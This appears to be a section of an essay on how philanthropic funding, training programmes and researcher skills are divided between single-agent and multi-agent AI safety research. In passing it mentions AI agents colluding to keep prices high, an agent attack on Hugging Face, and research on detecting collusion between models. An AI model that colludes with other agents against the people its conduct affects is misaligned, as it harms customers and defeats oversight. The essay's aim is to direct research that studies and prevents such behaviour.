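The Foresight Institute, which published *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total. Its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security invites work on preventing collusion, on agents that find and enforce mutually beneficial deals, and on AI that helps groups of people decide together. The joint call excludes the last of these. Foresight prefers working prototypes to pure theory and favours designs that keep influence from concentrating.

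Foresight's page lists eight recipients for multi-agent work but no amounts. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, so eight grants would probably total between $80,000 and $2.4 million over several years. That range is too wide to tell whether multi-agent work gets a tenth of Foresight's money or a third. At least one of its past projects explores safe multipolar AI scenarios, which shows the kind of work it expects.

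The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety organisations, reports its recommendations by recipient. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives each recipient a total that combines recommendations from three tracks and a calculated average recommender. Somebody would have to classify every recipient's work to calculate the share that goes to multi-agent research. The Fund has supported theory on groups of AI systems, and Coefficient Giving has supported tools for studying them, but no figure is available for the share of either funder's money that goes to such work.

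Publishing the figure would take little work. A funder could mark each grant as single-agent, multi-agent with one principal, or multi-agent with several, and report three totals a year. Other funders could then see how large the gap is instead of guessing from head counts, as they have to now.

### Hedges and single bets

Judged one at a time, the dedicated programmes barely hedge between the two futures.

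| Funder or programme | Money | Size of one grant | Where it pays off | Hedge or single bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15M founding commitment | £10,000 to $500,000 in published grants | Mostly in multipolar futures, but about a quarter may help in either | Single bet, with a small hedge |
| Joint call | Up to $10M | Up to $300,000, or up to $1M | Mostly in multipolar futures, though testbeds carry over | Single bet |
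| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Nearly £50M | Up to £3M | Mostly in multipolar futures, though some security tools carry over | Single bet |
| Alignment Project | Over £27M | £50,000 to £1M | Probably both | Probably a hedge, of unknown proportions |
| Foresight Institute | $4.5M to $5.5M a year | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Both, with an interest in multipolar futures | Hedge, of unknown proportions |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving | Not published by subject | Varies | Probably both | Can't tell |

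Organisations that fund a programme aimed at one of these futures often fund work relevant to the other too. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, both partners in the joint call, among the backers of the Alignment Project. ARIA also runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), which could help whether there is one powerful system or many. Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Besides conflict, it works on preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, a danger that would be especially serious if one of them controlled the dominant system.

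This arrangement is sensible because a mix of specialised projects can do better in both futures than one project designed to suit either, as the example of agendas P and Q showed. A specialised programme can also hire reviewers who know the subject. Only the overall split needs to be balanced, and it looks reasonable at first sight. If all of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $34 million) went to single-agent work, the $10 million joint call would be 23% of the two combined. The best share of researchers in the earlier example was 13%, but a field that starts far below its best share should get more than that share of new money.

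But these two pools are a small part of the spending. Companies pay for most of the more than 500 FTEs who work on post-training alignment, and no grant programme includes that work. A funder who looked only at grants would think multi-agent research was already well funded.

### When funders follow each other

The strategies so far all favour research on agents that belong to different principals, and the money has arrived quickly. Filling a gap makes sense for a small funder only until the gap closes, so the new programmes change what the next funder should do.

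The next table estimates by how much. It starts from 20 multi-agent and 1,600 other FTEs, as in the earlier calculation, and keeps the 1,600 fixed. The other assumptions are guesses: a 50% chance of a multipolar future, $150,000 a year for each researcher, two years of work from the joint call, and half of Scaling Trust's budget going to safety research over four years.

| Funding included | Multi-agent FTEs | Value of the next multi-agent researcher, relative to single-agent, if the work is worth 0.3 in a multipolar future | The same, if it is worth 0.05 |
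|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new money | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Joint call | 53 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Joint call and half of Scaling Trust | 105 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

A funder who rates multi-agent research highly should still add to it after this money arrives, although the advantage is only a fifth as large as before. One who rates it at 0.05 had a reason to fund it before June 2026 but probably doesn't have one now. If half the grants paid for work that would have happened anyway, the last row would have about 63 people and the two ratios would be 3.8 and 0.6, so neither funder's decision would change.

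The totals do not show a gap in funding for research on groups of agents that work for one principal. Most groups of agents today are of this kind, as the joint call's introduction acknowledges, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from one developer's agents. Yet the joint call covers only cases with several principals, and the Cooperative AI Foundation gives low priority to agents that share their goals. In the earlier split of multi-agent topics, a funder who gave a multipolar future a 50% chance should have assigned equal numbers to topics that need one principal and topics that need several.

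Companies have commercial reasons to do some of the one-principal work, but not to study failures that mostly harm outsiders, such as the missed sepsis cases. A project on how responsibility gets lost among copies of one model could therefore pass the philanthropic-fit test and still be out of scope. Such a project is probably the best opportunity for a new funder who wants to support multi-agent work without betting on whether the future will have one powerful AI system or many.

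The agreement among the five funders behind the joint call is also weaker evidence that the work is worth funding than it looks, because they don't represent five independent opinions. The three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Foundation, which are all partners in it. Two of the Foundation's trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind. A third, Clifton, wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's account of why AGIs might fight and is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Overlap like this is normal in a small field, and these people know the subject well.

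Funders who decide together can see their total spending, while five who each rushed to fill the same gap could overshoot it. Applicants also write one proposal instead of five. But joint decisions make it harder for unusual projects to get funded. Suppose a strange but good proposal has a 40% chance of convincing any one funder. If five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If they decide as one, it stays at 40%. A single decision also screens out more bad projects. One with a 10% chance at each funder has a 41% chance of getting money from at least one of five independent funders, but only a 10% chance with a single decision. Joint decisions therefore suit research that could do harm, such as training agents to influence each other, while independent decisions suit research whose worst outcome is wasted money. The actual call is between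 the two, because one partner can fund a project alone and add its own conditions.

Some rules are designed to make funders follow each other. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which pay out only as other people donate. To claim all of a $300,000 pledge, a recipient must raise $100,000 from outside donors if the Fund gives three dollars for each dollar raised, $300,000 if it gives one dollar, and $600,000 if it gives 50 cents. The Fund also gave applicants who accepted such pledges a boost in its evaluation. It hopes this will bring in more donors, which may happen for popular causes. But recipients working on a neglected subject may never find the outside money, so the pledges help least where one more grant would do the most good.

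Funders can make better-informed decisions about whether to follow each other if they share what they learn. The partners in the joint call will have paid for expert reviews of many proposals they can't afford to fund. With the applicants' permission, they could pass those reviews on to other funders. A funder who trusts the reviewers could pay for the best of the rejected projects, while one who wants an independent view could start with the proposals on which the reviewers disagreed most.

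## Who does the research, and how the work is divided

Grants produce research only if people with the right skills take them up. Four groups have most of the skills that multi-agent safety needs, but none has them all.

Academic game theorists know why cooperation breaks down, and computer scientists have spent decades building and training groups of software agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares this older research with work on language-model agents, warns that people who build groups of language models may waste effort on problems the older research has already addressed. Many of the academics, though, lack experience with the most capable models, which don't behave like the players in a textbook game. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued at a 2026 summer school that the field has to move beyond models of perfectly rational, hostile agents, according to the Cooperative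 AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026).

Economists contribute mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, someone who values a painting at £100 gains nothing by bidding £90. The lower bid wouldn't change the price they would pay, and they would lose the painting to a rival who bid £95. But the rule works only if bidders understand it and don't conspire, and agents built on language models may misunderstand it or collude.

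Security researchers assume that somebody will look for the weakest point and attack it, but many multi-agent failures have no attacker. For example, two pricing agents can raise prices without either one breaking a rule or hacking a system, so a search for intruders would find nothing.

Alignment teams inside AI companies can run large groups of the newest models, read the records of those runs and change how the models are trained. They have less reason to study harms that arise between companies, and they can't examine a rival's agents. A few people connect these teams to academic researchers. Thore Graepel, who co-wrote two papers that launched cooperative AI, now leads a Google DeepMind team on futures after AGI, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

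### Who should do what

Having each person work where they are most productive is the wrong way to divide the research, and so is having everyone split their time in the proportions that suit the whole field. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an interpretability researcher and a game theorist can each work in both fields, and an output of 1 is what an average researcher already in that field produces in a year.

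| | Output from a year of single-agent work | Output from a year of multi-agent work | Single-agent output lost per unit of multi-agent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Game theorist | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The interpretability researcher is better than the game theorist at both single-agent and multi-agent work. If each spends half the year on each field, together they produce 1.2 units of single-agent work and 0.9 of multi-agent work. If the game theorist does only multi-agent work and the interpretability researcher spends a tenth of the year on it, they still produce 0.9 units of multi-agent work, but 1.8 units of single-agent work, 50% more. Together they then spend 55% of their time on multi-agent work, though neither of them individually divides their time that way.

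Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on how much of one kind of work a person gives up to do the other. The interpretability researcher and the game theorist should each stay in their own field as long as a unit of multi-agent work is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of single-agent work. If it is worth more than 2, both should do multi-agent work, and if it is worth less than 0.5, both should do single-agent work.

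The earlier estimates of the next multi-agent researcher's value, after the new grants, were 2.3 for a funder who rates the research highly and 0.4 for one who doesn't. Both fall just outside that range, so each funder has a small reason to want one of these two people to change fields. By the first funder's estimate, the interpretability researcher would contribute 2.3 a year after switching instead of 2. By the second's, the game theorist would contribute 0.4 instead of 0.32.

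### The people entering the field

Most of the training programmes are small and hard to get into. The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship chose 14 fellows from 240 applications for 2026, or about 6%, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The first round had 177 applications, and the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) lists 16 fellows, or about 9%.

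Fellows receive annual budgets for conferences and computing. Those who rank in the top 1% of applicants, sometimes only two or three people, also get up to $40,000 a year for living expenses for up to three years. The others need another source of income, such as a university stipend.

Most of the 30 fellows from the two years study computer science or machine learning. None of their profiles mentions a doctorate in economics, though several work on algorithmic game theory. One 2026 fellow, at Carnegie Mellon University, uses interpretability to look for the internal mechanisms that let models collude. The division between the two people in the table is therefore less sharp than the example suggests, because a few topics require what the interpretability researcher already knows.

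The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school had over 65 participants in 2025 and 45 in August 2026. The drop is weak evidence of declining interest, because the Foundation described the 2026 event as an advanced programme for people already working in or studying cooperative AI.

AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town that ended in April 2026, with funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and others. The fellowship took ten fellows, about one in 100 applicants, according to the Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

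These figures can't be added up to get a head count, because some people took part in several programmes. Three of the four winners of the 2026 summer school's project prize were Foundation PhD fellows, and the winner of the poster prize was a 2025 fellow who had also worked as a research manager in Cape Town.

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports all three programmes, and until autumn 2026 it had no chief executive. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) names Brigit Goebelbecker, with a start date of October. She worked on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. The Foundation had advertised for someone who could attract a wider range of donors, and warned that its activities and even its understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. A change of direction at the Foundation would affect much of the field's training.

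### Money, mentors or access to models

The clearest evidence that a lack of money has limited the number of new researchers comes from a fellowship in Cape Town. In autumn 2025 its organisers had more than 1,000 applicants and had secured their mentors, but they could pay for only six fellows instead of the 12 to 15 they wanted, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Each fellow cost about $20,500, so another $185,000 would have paid for nine more.

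That page was an appeal for donations, and applications are a poor measure of talent. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) offered flights, accommodation and $3,000 a month to anyone from outstanding undergraduates to professors changing field, which would attract many people with only a passing interest. Even so, if 3% of the applicants could have done the work well, there were three suitable people for every place. However, PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, offered $300 for each referral who became a fellow in its 2025 programme, which included a cooperative AI track. This is weak evidence that strong candidates were scarce, since an organisation with plenty of them has little reason to pay for more.

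The field could run short of mentors next. Cape Town had eight mentors for its ten fellows, so it could have taken more fellows. But five of the eight also spoke at one of the two latest summer schools or supervise one of the Foundation's PhD fellows, so the field depends on a small group of senior people. If each of the eight could take three newcomers, Cape Town could have supervised 24 fellows. It could easily have used money for 15, but it would not have had enough mentors for 50.

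Access to models limits which questions outsiders can study. Computing made up 2% of the Cape Town budget, or about $410 per fellow, although the company Lambda also donated some. Fellows' projects included a tool for deliberation between agents, a test of whether agents know when to share private information, and a study of cooperation between similar agents. None of these requires inside access to an AI company. By contrast, the experiments on teams of Claude agents involved Anthropic staff, and METR's account of the July 2026 attack relied on records of OpenAI's agents.

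Outside researchers can study open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed models. They can't study the agents a company uses internally, or test whether changing how the company trains them would prevent collusion. More funding doesn't solve this unless the company agrees to give them access.

Nobody has measured whether the shortage of money, people or access to models matters most, but the joint call for multi-agent projects will provide some evidence. If its reviewers had to reject many good proposals, money is still short. If they struggled to find enough good proposals, there are too few people to do the work. If the funded projects mostly use small or older models, even though the partners prefer the most capable ones, the main constraint is probably access to those models.

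### A common vocabulary

People from these groups also use the same words for different things. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, ask alignment and multi-agent researchers to agree on a common framework, starting with the word "alignment". Alignment researchers use it to mean that an AI system acts according to human intentions and values. Some multi-agent researchers use it to mean that individual agents' goals agree with those of the group. In that second sense, two sellers' agents that keep prices high together are well aligned, even though their customers pay more.

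The paper separates three kinds:

- Objective alignment means that agents work towards completing their tasks.
- Human value alignment means that they respect basic values, such as protecting life.
- Preferential alignment means that each agent follows its own user's wishes.

Suppose agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. They all want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could quickly agree on a plan that delivers everything on time but leaves the worst-hit town without medicine because nobody powerful lives there. A researcher who measured only whether the agents completed the task would count this as a success.

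Carichon and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the different kinds of alignment as one problem, build tests designed to reveal misalignment between interacting agents, and make it possible to trace responsibility when several agents and users are involved.

The paper reports no experiments and borrows its ideas from psychology and the study of organisations. Carichon and colleagues say that these ideas may not transfer to AI and that researchers should treat them as hypotheses. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments have since partly supported one of them, that responsibility might get lost in groups of agents. A poster at the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 summer school disputed another, that agents will cooperate if they can build reputations, arguing that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation needs.

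There is a strong case for testing the kinds of alignment together, because fixing one can damage another. Treating them as a single problem is more doubtful. Sourbut and colleagues derived their theorem by splitting the principals' loss into failures of alignment, cooperation and calibration, each of which has a different remedy. From a single combined score, we could tell that the earthquake plan was bad, but not whether the charity's agent had ignored its instructions or had followed them and lost the negotiation.

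Holistic alignment, the paper's own ideal, also needs a way to settle disagreements. Carichon and colleagues accept that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone and suggest looking for Pareto-optimal plans, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If governments are dividing 100 doses and each wants more, giving all 100 to one government is Pareto-optimal, and so is an even split. The paper says researchers need well-defined measures to choose between such plans, so the hardest question, which plan is best, is left to whoever picks the measures.

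### Specialist and mixed teams

A funder could pay for separate teams of multi-agent specialists or place a few specialists inside alignment teams. Specialists work faster and go deeper. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that when researchers specialised by one standard deviation more, each of their papers received about 26% more citations. The benefit shrank as researchers gained experience but never became a disadvantage.

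Citations measure influence on other researchers, though, and multi-agent safety research protects people only if it reaches deployed systems. Suppose a separate team produces ten results a year, and a mixed team of the same size produces seven because its members spend time explaining their work to each other. If developers adopt 10% of the separate team's results, the mixed team does more good if developers adopt more than about 14% of its results. That threshold seems low, since methods for training agents to cooperate have mostly failed to reach the leading models. But nobody has measured the adoption rate for either kind of team.

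The better arrangement depends on the topic. A theorist who studies binding promises needs little from an AI company, and regular meetings with engineers might only slow the work down. Detecting collusion between models needs more collaboration. A game theorist can work out when agents would gain from colluding, an interpretability researcher can look for signs of it inside the models, a security specialist can try to evade the detector, and someone has to provide models worth testing.

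Separate teams also duplicate work, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* warns, but some duplication is useful. A 1990s experiment on bargaining between simple programs may be worth repeating on language models, because the results could differ. Repeating it is wasteful when the researchers don't know the original exists.

PIBBSS's 2025 programme fell between the two arrangements. Up to six fellows worked on cooperative AI but did everything else with the general group of AI safety fellows. This requires few extra resources and gives each group some idea of whom to ask about the other's work.

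### What it costs to change fields

Researchers also have to consider what happens if they train for one future and another arrives. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that scientists' new work has less impact the further it moves from their earlier work. The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). Papers that moved far were harder to publish, attracted fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most-cited 5%. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when papers on the disease received a lot of attention, those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the topic did markedly worse.

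*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline as early as doctoral admissions, before applicants have a reputation to lose. Those who got in after changing discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. There is suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three quarters of the admissions penalty. If the effect is real, a mentor who can write that letter is one of the most useful things a short fellowship can give a newcomer.

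Staying with the same topic has drawbacks too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that in the years after 2013, when deep learning transformed AI, researchers who stuck to their old topics published more papers but had less impact. *Become a better you* (2021) found that scientists who changed direction more had a larger increase in citations from their earlier work to their later work. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hill and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. A scientist who switches can improve on their own record and still do worse than they would have by staying. All of these studies observe people who chose whether to move, and those who moved probably differ in other ways from those who stayed.

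When a researcher changes fields, lost time is the easiest loss to estimate. *Personal observations on COVID-19 and the conduct and application of biomedical science* describes a gap of some years while a biomedical researcher sets up work on a new topic, then another year struggling to publish the first paper. AI researchers don't need to build a new laboratory, so two lost years may be a fair guess for a large move. Someone with *N* years of useful work ahead would then have *N* − 2 after switching, and each would have to be worth *N*/(*N* − 2) times as much to make up for the loss. Each year's work in the new field would have to be 11% more valuable for someone with 20 years ahead, 67% more valuable for someone with five, and three times as valuable for someone with three.

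The interpretability researcher in the earlier example would gain 15% a year by moving to multi-agent work at the ratio of 2.3, but would need more than 15 years to make up for the loss from switching. The game theorist would gain 25% by leaving multi-agent work at the ratio of 0.4, and would need more than ten. If the decisive period for AI is much shorter than that, neither should move, whichever funder is right. New money would do more good if spent on hiring people whose skills already fit and on influencing students who have not yet chosen a subject.

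The penalty for changing subjects grows with the distance between them, so a researcher can also reduce it by choosing a subject close to useful work in either future. Someone who studies bargaining between rival companies' agents, and then sees one company win, could move to studying how to supervise large groups of that company's agents, which is a much shorter move than going into interpretability. Someone who builds tests for groups of agents might hardly have to change subjects.

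*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) studied 2,094 particle physicists between 2000 and 2019 and found that those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research more as the field changed. It concludes that a varied portfolio is reasonable when the future is uncertain. The tenth of a year that the interpretability researcher spends on multi-agent work may therefore be worth more than the 0.1 units it produces, because it makes a later move easier.
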